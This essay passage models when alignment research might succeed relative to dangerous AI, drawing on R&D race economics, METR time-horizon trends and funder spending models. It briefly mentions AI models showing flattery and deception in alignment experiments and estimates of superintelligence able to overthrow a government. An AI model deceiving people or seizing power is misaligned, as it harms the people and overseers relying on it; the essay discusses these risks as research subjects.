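In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) gives another reason to doubt that more researchers always help. A second factory can double the output of robots, but a second team adds no new idea if it finds the same one as the first. Research therefore speeds up only as far as people can split it into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell argues that a field can use only so much effort at any given time, and that better tools raise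 this limit. For example, an accurate simulator of a production line would let engineers test many changes at once instead of one after another. Nobody has measured the limit for AI research, and Trammell says the question has barely been studied.

*A note about differential technological development* suggests that theoretical work on alignment is generally harder to do in parallel than observation. Many people can study the behaviour of present AI systems at the same time, but finding the right concepts for thinking about minds is slower. In the worst case, a new generation of researchers must grow up with a half-finished theory before anyone sees how to improve it.

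Commenters on the essay debated how much of alignment is theory. One pointed out that the essay's examples of sequential work were nearly all mathematical, and that engineering can absorb many more people, as rapid technological progress in wartime shows. Another replied that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows even in principle what solving it would involve. Once a framework exists, an enormous number of engineers could work within it at once. A third thought the essay's conclusion might not hold if practical alignment methods, without a complete theory, were good enough for AI up to a certain level. A single field can also include both kinds of work. Much of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, can be divided among many people, but somebody first had to find a good way to interpret each new type of model.

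An older version of this argument concerns economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), Yudkowsky thought the most likely reason for failing to build friendly AI (FAI, an early term for aligned AI) was the problem's "total serial research depth". Katja Grace summarizes the reasoning in her response, *Economic growth and parallelization of work*. Safety research probably depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so it gains less when a richer economy can pay for more researchers. Slower growth would then give friendly AI a better chance.

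In a comment on Yudkowsky's essay, Wei Dai gave a numerical example of a race between two projects that each require a fixed amount of work. Unfriendly AI needs 1,000 units of work and receives 10 a year, while friendly AI needs 2,000 and receives 1 a year. Without growth, unfriendly AI arrives in 100 years. If both efforts grow by 5 percent a year, it arrives in about 35. In both cases friendly AI has completed only 100 of its 2,000 units by then, so growth that speeds up both sides equally doesn't change how far behind it is. But growth does remove about 65 years in which something else might have changed the odds. Paul Christiano objected that the case for slower growth requires a long list of claims to all be true, including that friendly AI depends mainly on a theory of stable goals. He thought it very unlikely that this would be the most important effect of economic progress.

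An experiment with AI agents offers some evidence on how far alignment research can be divided among workers. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) had nine copies of Anthropic's model Claude research how to train a strong AI model with only a weaker model as its supervisor. The agents did 800 hours of work in five days and closed 97 percent of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in seven days. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

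The same experiment also shows limits. When the agents all started without assigned directions, they soon crowded into a few approaches and progressed more slowly than agents that each began with a different one. One of the best methods the agents found brought no measurable improvement when Wen and colleagues tried it in Anthropic's production training. The task also suited parallel work because it had an automatic score and each training run took less than two hours.

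Many alignment problems lack both advantages. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had teams of five agents reduce ten known faults in AI models, such as flattery and deception, using training runs of about 30 minutes. They expect harder faults to appear only when an AI system works on its own for days, so researchers may need many long runs to observe them reliably. Forty successive experiments take less than four days if each lasts two hours, but more than eleven weeks if each lasts two days. Extra agents can't shorten that time if each experiment depends on the result of the last.

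## Estimate the rates when the difficulty is unknown

The formula *a*/(*a* + *c*) and its staged versions assume that alignment is possible and that its pace is known. Most patent-race models assume the same about inventions. A search with a constant hazard rate must succeed eventually, so assuming such a rate means assuming that there is something to find. Hussain's *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties* describes a race where this was reasonable. In the 1970s the drug company Eli Lilly organised a race to develop synthetic human insulin, and all four stages seemed feasible. The paper's other example is cold fusion, where the assumption was not reasonable. In 1989 two scientists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced energy by fusion at room temperature. Most attempts to repeat the experiment failed, and research tapered off, though a few scientists continued.

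### Alignment may be impossible

Suppose alignment is solvable with probability *p*, and research has a hazard rate of *a* if it is. After *t* years without success, Bayes' rule gives a new probability that it is solvable:

*p*(*t*) = *p*e^(−*at*) / (*p*e^(−*at*) + 1 − *p*).

The numerator is the chance that alignment is solvable but researchers have not yet solved it. The denominator adds the chance that it is not solvable. If *p* starts at 50 percent and *a* is 1/6 a year, the probability that alignment is solvable falls to 27 percent after six years without success.

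In the running example, a 50 percent chance that alignment is impossible halves the chance that alignment comes before the deadline, from 33.3 to 16.7 percent. It also halves the benefit of anything that helps the research, so a one-year head start adds 5.1 percentage points instead of 10.2. If six years pass and neither alignment nor the deadline has arrived, the chance that alignment comes first falls to 9 percent.

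*p* falls as the amount of failed research grows, and the number of years matters only because it affects that amount. If a field doubled its hazard rate, *p* would fall to 27 percent after three years without success.

In a patent race, this pessimism changes how much firms spend. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, show that firms unsure of the hazard rate cut their investment as failures accumulate and may leave the race. Hussain studies the case in which the invention may be impossible, and finds that each firm's research effort equals the effort it would make if it were certain of feasibility, multiplied by the probability it currently assigns to feasibility. Extra rivals make every firm work harder at first, but they also add failures for everyone to learn from, so a race with many firms can end up with less research than a race with few. With free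 entry, Hussain's race lasts an instant, because an unlimited number of firms fail at once and all conclude that the invention is infeasible.

The updating also applies to alignment, but the falling effort applies less well. A firm that gives up on an invention loses nothing more, whereas the danger from capable AI remains if alignment researchers give up. A field with few trained people might sensibly keep employing all of them even after the estimate falls from 50 percent to 27 percent.

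### The rate may be anywhere in a range

A less extreme assumption is that alignment has some constant hazard rate but nobody knows what it is. A *gamma distribution* is a convenient way to describe the possible rates. It has two parameters, a shape *r* and a time *b*, and an average rate of *r*/*b*. The chance that research is still unfinished at time *t* is then

(*b*/(*b* + *t*))^*r*,

and the hazard rate, as estimated by someone who has watched the research fail until then, is

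*r*/(*b* + *t*).

The estimated success rate falls the longer researchers go without succeeding, even though the true rate, whatever it is, stays constant. If the true rate were high, they would probably have succeeded already, so continued failure suggests that it is low.

With *r* = 2 and *b* = 6 years, the expected alignment date is 6 years away, as in the running example. The estimated hazard rate starts at 1/3 a year and halves to 1/6 after six years of failure, while the expected remaining wait grows from 6 years to 12. Each unsuccessful year therefore adds a year to the expected remaining wait, whereas it would subtract a year if the amount of work were fixed and change nothing if the hazard rate were known and constant.

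Uncertainty about the rate nevertheless improves the initial odds, again because of Jensen's inequality. Alignment has a 44.5 percent chance of coming before the memoryless capability date, compared with 33.3 percent when the rate is known. This advantage wears off as time passes with neither date arriving. The chance falls to 41.2 percent after one year and to about 30 percent after six.

### Learning from other groups

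A group can also learn about difficulty from the success of others. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a race with an intermediate stage in which no firm knows the true hazard rate. If a rival passes the stage first, a firm is less likely to win because it is now behind, but the rival's success also suggests that the project is easier than the firm feared.

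A hypothetical example shows how much a rival's success can raise a firm's estimate of its own rate. Suppose the hazard rate for passing the first stage is either 0.5 or 0.1 a year, the same for both firms, and each value is equally likely. After a year in which neither firm passes, the chance that the rate is the high one falls to 31 percent, and each firm estimates its rate at 0.22 a year. If the rival then passes, that chance rises to 69 percent and the other firm's estimate to 0.38. In Choi's model, the follower speeds up. According to Hussain, this reverses a finding of Fudenberg and colleagues, in whose model a firm drops out as soon as its rival is slightly ahead.

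For alignment groups with a shared goal, the bad news largely disappears. Nobody loses a prize when another group finds a method first, and if that group publishes, everyone can start from the next stage. The value of the good news depends on whether later stages resemble the one just passed. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, first written for staff at Anthropic, evhub (2025) judges most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. On that view, success with today's models is weak evidence of how hard the rest will be.

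Groups that learn from one another's attempts also have a reason to wait. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) studies this using a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between a familiar option and a risky one whose value players discover by trying it. Players see one another's results, so information is a public good and each player is tempted to let others do the experimenting. But players may experiment more now if good results would prompt others to experiment later and share what they learn.

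*Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) brought this closer to a discovery race. Its risky option may pay off after exponentially distributed waits, or it may be worthless, and the longer it goes without paying off, the more pessimistic everyone becomes. When players' strategies depend only on their shared belief that the option is good, every equilibrium has too little experimentation. There is no equilibrium in which all the players experiment until the belief falls below some cut-off and then stop. In some equilibria they switch back and forth between experimenting and free-riding.

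A simplified case, which ignores interest and deadlines, illustrates the shortfall. Five teams are considering a method with a 50 percent chance of being workable. If it is, a team working on it succeeds at a rate of 1/6 a year. Each year of work costs a team 1 unit, and a success is worth 20 units to each of the five. If every team counts only its own benefit, all work stops once the chance that the method is workable falls to 30 percent, after about 5 team-years without success. If they counted the benefit to all five, they would continue until it fell to 6 percent, after about 16.5 team-years.

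Sharing a goal does not solve this problem. *Collaborating* (Bonatti and Hörner, 2011) models people who work together on an uncertain project and cannot see each other's effort. Team members still free-ride, and they also procrastinate, so the expected delay grows with the size of the team. Deadlines help, but better monitoring may not.

A shared goal removes some of the waste found in patent races. In Das and Klein (2020), *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, two firms choose between an established method and an untested one. If they are equally good at the new method, they choose efficiently. If one is weaker and patents are strong, the weaker firm keeps trying the new method for too long, because it would rather make the discovery itself than leave it to its rival. Das and Klein also describe a model by Akcigit and Liu in which a firm hides a dead end so that competitors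 waste time on it. Alignment groups that only want the problem solved have no reason to hide dead ends or to persist with a method just to make the discovery themselves.

But publication may increase free-riding. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, prove that keeping outcomes private always leads to at least as much experimentation as making them public. This is a weak argument for secrecy in alignment, because researchers use published results to develop new methods as well as to judge the ones already tried.

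Free-riding is probably a smaller problem among alignment groups than these models suggest. A group that waits for others to test one method usually works on another, so the likely loss is that slow, uncertain methods get too little attention. Waiting is also risky, because in the running example dangerously capable AI has a 28 percent chance of arriving during any one-year wait. The temptation to wait is stronger for an AI lab, which can put the computing power it saves into its products. Learning from other groups' failures should work better in alignment than in a patent race, if groups publish them.

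### An unknown amount of work

Alignment might instead need a fixed amount of work that nobody can estimate. Owen Cotton-Barratt's essay for the Global Priorities Project, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, assumes that a problem is completely solved once it receives *D* units of resources, and that anything less achieves nothing. The essay is meant for problems where even the order of magnitude of *D* is unclear, such as building an economical fusion reactor or writing down a precise description of human values.

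Cotton-Barratt suggests treating *D* as *log-uniform*, which makes it equally likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000. If *D* lies somewhere between *x* and *y*, the chance of success by the time researchers have spent *z* is

Pr(*D* ≤ *z*) = ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*).

The returns are logarithmic, so every doubling of total research adds the same probability of solving alignment. If alignment needs between 10 and 10,000 researcher-years, going from 20 to 40 adds 10 percentage points, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000.

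These are probabilities as seen before any work begins. If researchers have already spent 1,000 researcher-years without success, the easier possibilities are gone and the next doubling has a 30 percent chance. In general, the chance of success from one more unit of work after *z* units have failed is

1/(*z* ln(*y*/*z*)).

This rate falls as work continues, until *z* reaches about 37 percent of *y*. It then rises, because the work is nearing the upper limit and the problem must be solved before that point.

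The 30 percent therefore depends on the limit of 10,000. If *D* could be as high as a million researcher-years, the next doubling after 1,000 has only a 10 percent chance. Raising the limit a hundredfold thus lowers the chance by only a factor of three. In a follow-up essay, Cotton-Barratt points out that errors in the possible difficulty rarely change the estimated value of research by more than a factor of ten or so, because the estimate depends on the logarithm of the difficulty.

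Cotton-Barratt also considers a Pareto distribution, which has no upper limit. The chance of success from another unit of work is then *α*/*z*, where *α* is a constant and *z* is the work already done. The gamma-distributed rate gives almost the same formula, *r*/(*b* + *t*). An unknown constant rate can therefore be hard to distinguish from an unknown fixed amount of required work, because in both cases the estimated hazard rate is roughly inversely proportional to the work already done.

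Cotton-Barratt's follow-up shows that if total research grows exponentially, each year has the same chance of containing the solution, as judged from today, until the total reaches the upper limit. Suppose researchers have already put in 1,000 researcher-years, the limit is 10,000, and the total grows by 21 percent a year. The alignment date is equally likely to fall at any time in the next 12 years, with an average of 6. It has a 24.5 percent chance of coming before the memoryless capability date.

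The model fits badly where researchers know more than it assumes. A problem may include a long, predictable part, such as months of testing, which rules out an early finish. There may also be a slow but sure method, in which case many of the possible values of *D* cluster around the effort it requires. Updating on failure makes sense only if researchers would have recognised success, which is doubtful for alignment. When a commenter asked about problems that may be impossible, Cotton-Barratt replied that research is then worth *p* times what it would be if the problem were surely solvable.

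### Evidence about the capability date

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has tracked one measure of capability for several years. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) defined a model's *time horizon* as how long people typically take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. They timed experts on a set of mostly software tasks and found a horizon of around 110 minutes for OpenAI's model o3. The horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

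A steady trend like this fits cumulative progress much better than a constant hazard rate. With a constant rate, the expected wait would still be 3 years after a year without dangerously capable AI. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon leaves fewer to go. Reaching a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year, would take 6.2 more doublings, which is 22 months at the present pace. Ten working years would take 34 months. Neither is an established threshold for danger. A 10 percent error in the doubling time moves the first date by about two months, whereas a tenfold error in the threshold moves it by a year. If the threshold is equally likely to lie at any doubling in some range, the capability date is equally likely to fall at any time in the corresponding period, as in Cotton-Barratt's model with growing research.

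The doubling time looks fairly secure. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or about four months of progress. The error for a single model can be larger. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the present pace, going from the lower bound to the upper would take 13 months. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may also not always be equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes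 to 5 hours.

The larger doubt is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizon was 33 times the one OpenAI observed. If real-world horizons grew as fast as METR's, that gap would delay any given level by 18 months. Naam finds that they grow more slowly, which would make the delay longer. METR's own tests also showed that AI was weak on tasks that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the opposite possibility, that the pace may jump once AI does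 much of the research.

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, gives a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). The running example's average of 3 years until dangerously capable AI arrives implies a 28 percent chance of arrival within a year, so it is not extreme by comparison.

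### Evidence about the alignment date

There is much less evidence about the alignment date. The few numerical estimates come from a meeting and a survey, both in 2022. The latest date anyone gave at the meeting, held by Apart Research, was 2037. The median in the survey, which was used for the race simulation, was 2060, more than two decades later. Both groups were already concerned with AI risk, and neither had a measure like the time horizon to extrapolate.

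Statements from 2025 and 2026 tend to describe what would happen if capable AI arrived soon, without estimating when alignment will be solved. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) had seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone built it in 2027. *The Problem* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2024, last revised December 2025) predicts an unprecedented catastrophe if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, which implies that alignment will be solved in the 2030s or later, if at all. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and hopes that AI systems will work out the solution. If they do, the alignment date depends on the capability date, and there is no independent rate to estimate.

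One can turn some of these statements into a rate, though only a rough one. If alignment has a chance *q* of coming first and capability has a constant rate *c*, then

*a* = *cq*/(1 − *q*).

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) gives about a 50 percent chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. If late alignment always meant extinction and nothing else caused it, *q* would be 50 percent and *a* would equal *c*, which is 1/3 a year in the running example. If people sometimes survive late alignment, alignment must be late more than half the time, and *a* is lower. Any error in *c* also carries over to *a*, so the calculation is more useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent than as evidence about alignment.

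### Choosing a distribution

With evidence this uneven, the choice of distribution should be explicit and easy to change.

1. Say what each date refers to. Mowshowitz lists six events that people mean by an AI timeline, from the first system with some particular ability to the point of no return and human extinction. The useful deadline is the last moment at which a solution would still help.
2. Set aside a probability that alignment, in the sense chosen, is impossible. Do the remaining steps on the assumption that it is possible, and multiply the final chance by the probability that it is.
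3. Ask what an unsuccessful year leaves behind. If it leaves usable results, use stages or a fixed amount of work. If it leaves only a list of failed ideas, use a constant rate.
4. Choose a range for the rate or the work. Cotton-Barratt's rough test for deep uncertainty is that no tenfold range should contain more than 30 percent of the probability. A log-uniform range from 10 to 10,000 narrowly fails, with 33 percent in each tenfold step, so someone who is truly that ignorant needs a wider one.
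5. Update on the failures so far, counting only research that would have produced a recognisable success.
6. Recalculate with other distributions that have the same expected dates, and then with other dates. Report the whole range of answers.

The table applies the last step to the running example. Where the amount of work needed is unknown, it assumes that 1,000 researcher-years have been spent without success and that the limit is 10,000. The expected alignment date is 6 years away in every case except those where alignment may be impossible.

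| Belief about alignment | Memoryless capability date | The same, after a year in which neither date arrives | Capability date equally likely at any time in the next 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, unknown (gamma) | 44.5% | 41.2% | 50.0% |
| Constant rate, known | 33.3% | 33.3% | 36.8% |
| Unknown work, steady research | 33.0% | 30.8% | 36.1% |
| Unknown work, total growing 21 percent a year | 24.5% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
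| Constant rate, known, but a 50 percent chance that alignment is impossible | 16.7% | 15.3% | 18.4% |
| Fixed work, known | 13.5% | 18.9% | 0% |

The chance that alignment comes first ranges from 13.5 to 44.5 percent in the first column. Moving the expected capability date from 3 years to 4 in the known-rate case raises it only from 33.3 to 40 percent. Someone unsure which row to use could start with the second column and ask whether another year with neither a solution nor dangerous AI would make them more or less hopeful. Such a year is a reason for more hope only if the amount of work is known, or if it is unknown but research is growing.

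## Decide when to spend research effort

In the models so far, research effort either stays level or grows at an assumed rate. In practice, somebody chooses it. Suppose one funder pays for all alignment research out of a limited budget. Money held back earns interest and may later go to problems that researchers have come to understand better, but the capability date may arrive before the funder spends it.

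### One project and no deadline

Economists first studied the timing of research spending for a single firm with one project and no rivals. Lucas's *Optimal Management of a Research and Development Project* (1971) covers projects with known and random completion dates, and *Optimal Dynamic R&D Programs* (1985) extends the analysis. In the later paper, by Grossman and Shapiro, the firm earns nothing until it finishes the project. Spending faster speeds up progress, but with diminishing returns.

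Write *f*(*x*) for the yearly progress that comes from spending at rate *x*, and *r* for the interest rate. If the firm knows how much work the project needs, the cheapest way to finish by any given date is to let *f*′(*x*), the progress bought by the last dollar, fall at the rate *r*:

*f*′(*x*ₜ) = *f*′(*x*₀) e^(−*rt*).

With diminishing returns, a falling *f*′ means that spending rises over time. The firm delays some of its spending because a later payment costs less in today's money. If progress is proportional to the square root of spending, as in Reinganum's model, and the interest rate is 5 percent, spending rises by about 10 percent a year.

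If research is memoryless, the best effort is constant, because a year of failure gives the firm no reason to change its plan. If research proceeds in stages, effort stays level within each stage and jumps when the firm completes one, because the prize is then closer and worth more today. This happens even if all the stages are equally hard. If the difficulty is unknown, effort rises and falls with the project's current value. Effort drops suddenly when an important experiment fails, which Grossman and Shapiro call a "disappointment effect".

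In *IR&D Project Data and Theories of R&D Investment*, Lichtenberg (1988) compared the theory with records of research projects at American defence contractors. On average, firms planned to put 1.3 times as much labour into a continuing project over the next year as they had put in per year so far. Their plans exceeded the labour they later used by about 14 percent, which accounts for roughly half of the planned increase. The theory also suggests a flatter path for basic research, where the difficulty is less certain, but Lichtenberg found no such difference.

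### Adding an uncertain deadline

Grossman and Shapiro's firm changes its effort over time only because it discounts the future. An alignment funder also has to consider the deadline. The closest economic model is in Kamien and Schwartz's *Risky R & D with Rivalry* (1974). In that model, a firm does not know how much effort its project needs, and a rival may finish first at a hazard rate that the firm cannot influence. This hazard rate adds to the interest rate in the equation for the best spending plan. The deadline in the running example would therefore have the same effect as raising the annual interest rate by 33 percentage points.

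Kamien and Schwartz assume that the rival's hazard rate and the firm's own chance of success per unit of effort never fall. Under these assumptions, planned spending rises until the race ends. The threat of a rival may make the firm start more slowly, or not at all, because a firm that loses early keeps what it has not yet spent.

That reason for holding back does not apply to alignment. Unspent money is worth little to the funder after a catastrophe, so a funder who cares only about preventing one should plan to spend the whole budget and needs only to decide when.

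Suppose each unit of research reduces the danger by the same amount, provided that researchers complete it before the capability date. Waiting earns interest at rate *r*, and a given amount of spending may buy more research each year, say at a growth rate *g*, because researchers know more or have better tools. Against this stands the hazard rate *c* of the deadline. The gains and losses from moving a dollar slightly later balance, with spending held level, when

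*r* + *g* = *c*.

If the left side is smaller, the funder should spend sooner. In the running example, a dollar held for a year has a 28 percent chance of coming too late, so it must buy 40 percent more research to make up for the risk. Even with 5 percent interest, research would have to become 33 percent more productive in that year. If the expected capability date were 30 years away, interest alone would justify some waiting.

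Because research has diminishing returns, the funder does not spend everything at once. If a year's research is proportional to *x*^*η*, where *x* is that year's spending and *η* is between 0 and 1, the best plan changes spending at the rate (*r* + *g* − *c*)/(1 − *η*) and spends a constant share of the remaining money. The table uses 5 percent for *r*, zero for *g* and 0.3 for *η*, so doubling spending buys 23 percent more research.

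| Expected capability date | Yearly rate of spending, as a share of remaining money | Change in spending each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 45% | falls by 33% |
| 10 years | 12% | falls by 7% |
| 30 years | 2.6% | rises by 2.4% |

In the running example, the funder would spend about 37 percent of the original budget in the first year. The yearly rate is higher, at 45 percent, because it applies to a shrinking sum. If research became 10 percent more productive each year, the rate would fall to 31 percent.

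This plan depends on partial progress being useful. If the research is not useful until a fixed amount of work is done, the funder should finish as early as the budget allows. Grossman and Shapiro's rule then applies unchanged. With the same figures, spending rises by about 7 percent a year, and the funder spends the last dollar on the day the work is done.

If the research is memoryless and the budget limited, spending in the running example should fall even faster than in the table. Messica and David found in *Optimal expenditure patterns for risky R&D projects with time-dependent returns* that, for projects with a constant completion rate, the best spending over time has a similar shape to the expected return. A memoryless deadline makes the expected return fall steadily, since a later discovery is less likely to come in time.

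A known deadline can have the opposite effect. In Reinganum's memoryless race, effort rises all the way to Doomsday. A firm that fails early still has many chances left, so it gains less from an immediate success than a firm with only a few days to go. But this reasoning assumes that money left unspent after a success has value. If the budget is fixed, earns no interest and has no other use, it is best to spend it at an even pace until the known deadline.

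### Extra weight for early deadlines

A funder must also choose which possible deadlines to prepare for. Research that assumes dangerous AI will resemble present systems may help if that AI arrives soon but be useless if it arrives much later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that early deadlines deserve more weight than their probability alone would give them.

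Returns are logarithmic in Cotton-Barratt's model of unknown difficulty, so an extra unit of work adds less the more total work is done by the deadline. It therefore adds more if the deadline is early. In the earlier example, a field has 1,000 researcher-years behind it and the total grows by 21 percent a year. An extra researcher-year in that field adds 2.6 times as much if the deadline falls after one year as if it falls after six.

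Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years of 2015 with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. The value of work on the early case, relative to the late one, is the product of three ratios:

(probability, early ÷ late) × (usefulness of present work, early ÷ late) × (total work, late ÷ early).

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave guesses with medians of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. By this estimate, work on the early case was about three times as valuable, even though that case was less than a quarter as likely.

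The result reverses if present work attracts more work. In a second model, effort on each problem grows exponentially from what people have already done, so an early boost keeps adding work until the deadline. The comparison then depends only on past work, not on the total work still to come. With a median guess of 3 for the ratio of past work between the two cases, the relative value is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the late case. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models, and warned that using another person's guesses could change the answer.

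The philosopher Toby Ord argued that early effort should mostly go to setting a direction and building the field. His advice fits the late case better. In the running example, someone who needs two years of training has only a 51 percent chance of finishing before the capability date, and would still have to do useful work after that.

### A model with research, influence and a warning

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a much more detailed model of the funder's problem. A single funder controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. The stock of research *R* changes according to

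d*R*/d*t* = *x*^*η* *R*^*α* + *λR*.

Here *x* is the rate of spending on research, and *η*, again 0.3, sets the diminishing returns. The exponent *α* lets existing research make new research cheaper or more expensive. A negative *λ* means research loses relevance as AI changes, a loss which Cook and Corlouer put at about 3 percent a year.

Influence follows a similar equation, with stronger diminishing returns and a half-life of only 2.8 years. Competition from other groups also raises its cost, eventually to 50 times the 2015 level.

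The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives at that level, the chance that it goes well is

*Q* = 1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀))).

This curve is S-shaped. More preparation helps little at first, then a great deal around the level *S*₀, and then little again. The number *l* sets how steep the middle is. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximise

*U* = ∫₀^∞ *Q*(*t*) *p*(*t*) e^(−*ρt*) d*t*,

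where *p*(*t*) is the probability density of AGI's arrival date. The discount rate *ρ*, set at 2 percent a year, allows for other disasters that would make the work irrelevant.

The table gives the best average yearly spending from 2022 to 2030, as a rough share of the funder's capital. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean chances of 25, 10 and 4 percent, respectively, that AGI would have gone well if it had arrived in 2022.

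| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend at least 5 percent of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35 percent. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent. Compared with spending a constant 4 percent, the best plan raised *U* by 39 percent in the medium case with a 2030 median, but by less than 2 percent in the hard case with a 2050 median.

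The S-shaped curve explains why greater difficulty raises spending when AGI is near and lowers it when AGI is far off. A funder far from the steep part of the curve gains little from a small effort. If time is short, the funder has to spend quickly to reach the steep part, but with more time, saving first may be a better way to get there.

The model can also include a "fire alarm", a warning that reveals exactly when AGI will arrive. If the funder could spend 10 percent of the remaining money in the six months after a warning, *U* rose by 36 percent. With a year's warning and 20 percent of the money, the increase was 56 percent. The warning also increased the best rate of spending beforehand, although one might expect the funder to save up for it. The spending rates in the table assume no warning.

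Cook chose the values for the model's roughly 40 adjustable inputs, some after only five minutes of thought. When Cook later replaced the single guesses with ranges, the best constant spending rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. The best two-phase plan spent about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These results still support spending more than 3 percent, but give much less support to a figure like 35 percent.

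### Objections to the model

Trammell commented that the model was largely on the right track for someone who could allocate the entire AI safety budget, but that it contained mistakes large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. One was that the value of spending after the warning, relative to spending before it, seemed to depend on the unit of money.

The problem comes from using different exponents for the two periods. Cook and Corlouer set the research exponent *η* to 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it. Entering the same budget in thousands of dollars instead of millions makes every number 1,000 times larger, which multiplies research before the warning by 7.9 but research after it by only 1.4.

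Cook replied that the main results assume no spending after a warning, so the error does not affect them. A later version would use the same exponent in both periods and multiply the later returns by a constant. Cook's reply is a fair defence of the spending rates in the table, but the estimated benefits of a warning need recalculating.

Trammell also questioned the assumption of a single funder. Someone who controls only part of the money has to consider how other funders and AI developers will respond, which makes the problem a game. For instance, if others will fund urgent work anyway, a patient funder may do better to save. Trammell's own model treated the problem as a game, which partly explained its different conclusions. Cook thought that treating the funders as one actor was a good enough approximation because they shared a goal, and guessed that their work had little effect on how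 much the labs put into capabilities.

The assumption about the labs now looks weaker than the one about the funders, given how much alignment research the labs do themselves. Cook and Corlouer considered the model's treatment of research by outsiders its biggest weakness. Leaving out this research hardly matters if there is very little of it, but a great deal of it would make the funder's own schedule almost irrelevant.

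### When leftover money has value

Dickens's *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety* gives much lower spending rates. In its model, AGI is safe if total research spending has reached some required amount by the time it arrives, and otherwise everyone dies. Both the required amount and the arrival date follow log-normal distributions (their logarithms follow bell curves). Once a decade, funders decide how much to spend, and they invest the rest.

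If the median AGI date is around 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3 percent of capital a year. If the median is only a decade away, the best rate is 5 percent a year for the first decade. If it is a century away, funders should spend nothing for 50 years and then about 1 percent a year.

These rates are low largely because Dickens's model values money left over after safe AGI arrives, in proportion to the logarithm of the amount. An earlier version, which only minimised the chance of extinction, spent a much larger share each decade and sometimes the entire budget. Dickens thought that version made the question trivial because funders had no other use for their money. The funder in Cook and Corlouer's model has no other use for it either. Much of the difference between 5 percent and 35 percent therefore comes from different assumptions about what the money is for, which better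 forecasts of AI would not resolve.

### Shorter timelines and larger budgets

The inputs to Cook and Corlouer's model are now out of date. They gave the funder $4 billion to start with, based on an estimate of the money committed to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of that estimate, and his company FTX went bankrupt the next month. They also assumed that capital was growing by 20 percent a year. Their middle case used a median AGI date of 2040.

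Shorter timelines favour faster spending in all three models: the simple rule *r* + *g* = *c*, Cook and Corlouer's model and Dickens's. The S-shaped curve can produce exceptions when success soon is very unlikely and saving would make a real difference later, but Cook and Corlouer found these only occasionally.

The exact date matters less than the general range. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compared a median AI timeline of 2027 with one of 2039. A funder gained 35 to 40 percent in *U* by changing plans after going from near certainty in the 2039 forecast to being convinced of the 2027 one. Changing confidence in either forecast by less than 10 percentage points made almost no difference.

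Whether a larger budget changes the best share to spend depends on the returns. Under the simple rule, that share is the same for any budget. On Cook and Corlouer's curve, a funder with ten times the money should spend a much larger share, because the funder can reach the steep part of the curve.

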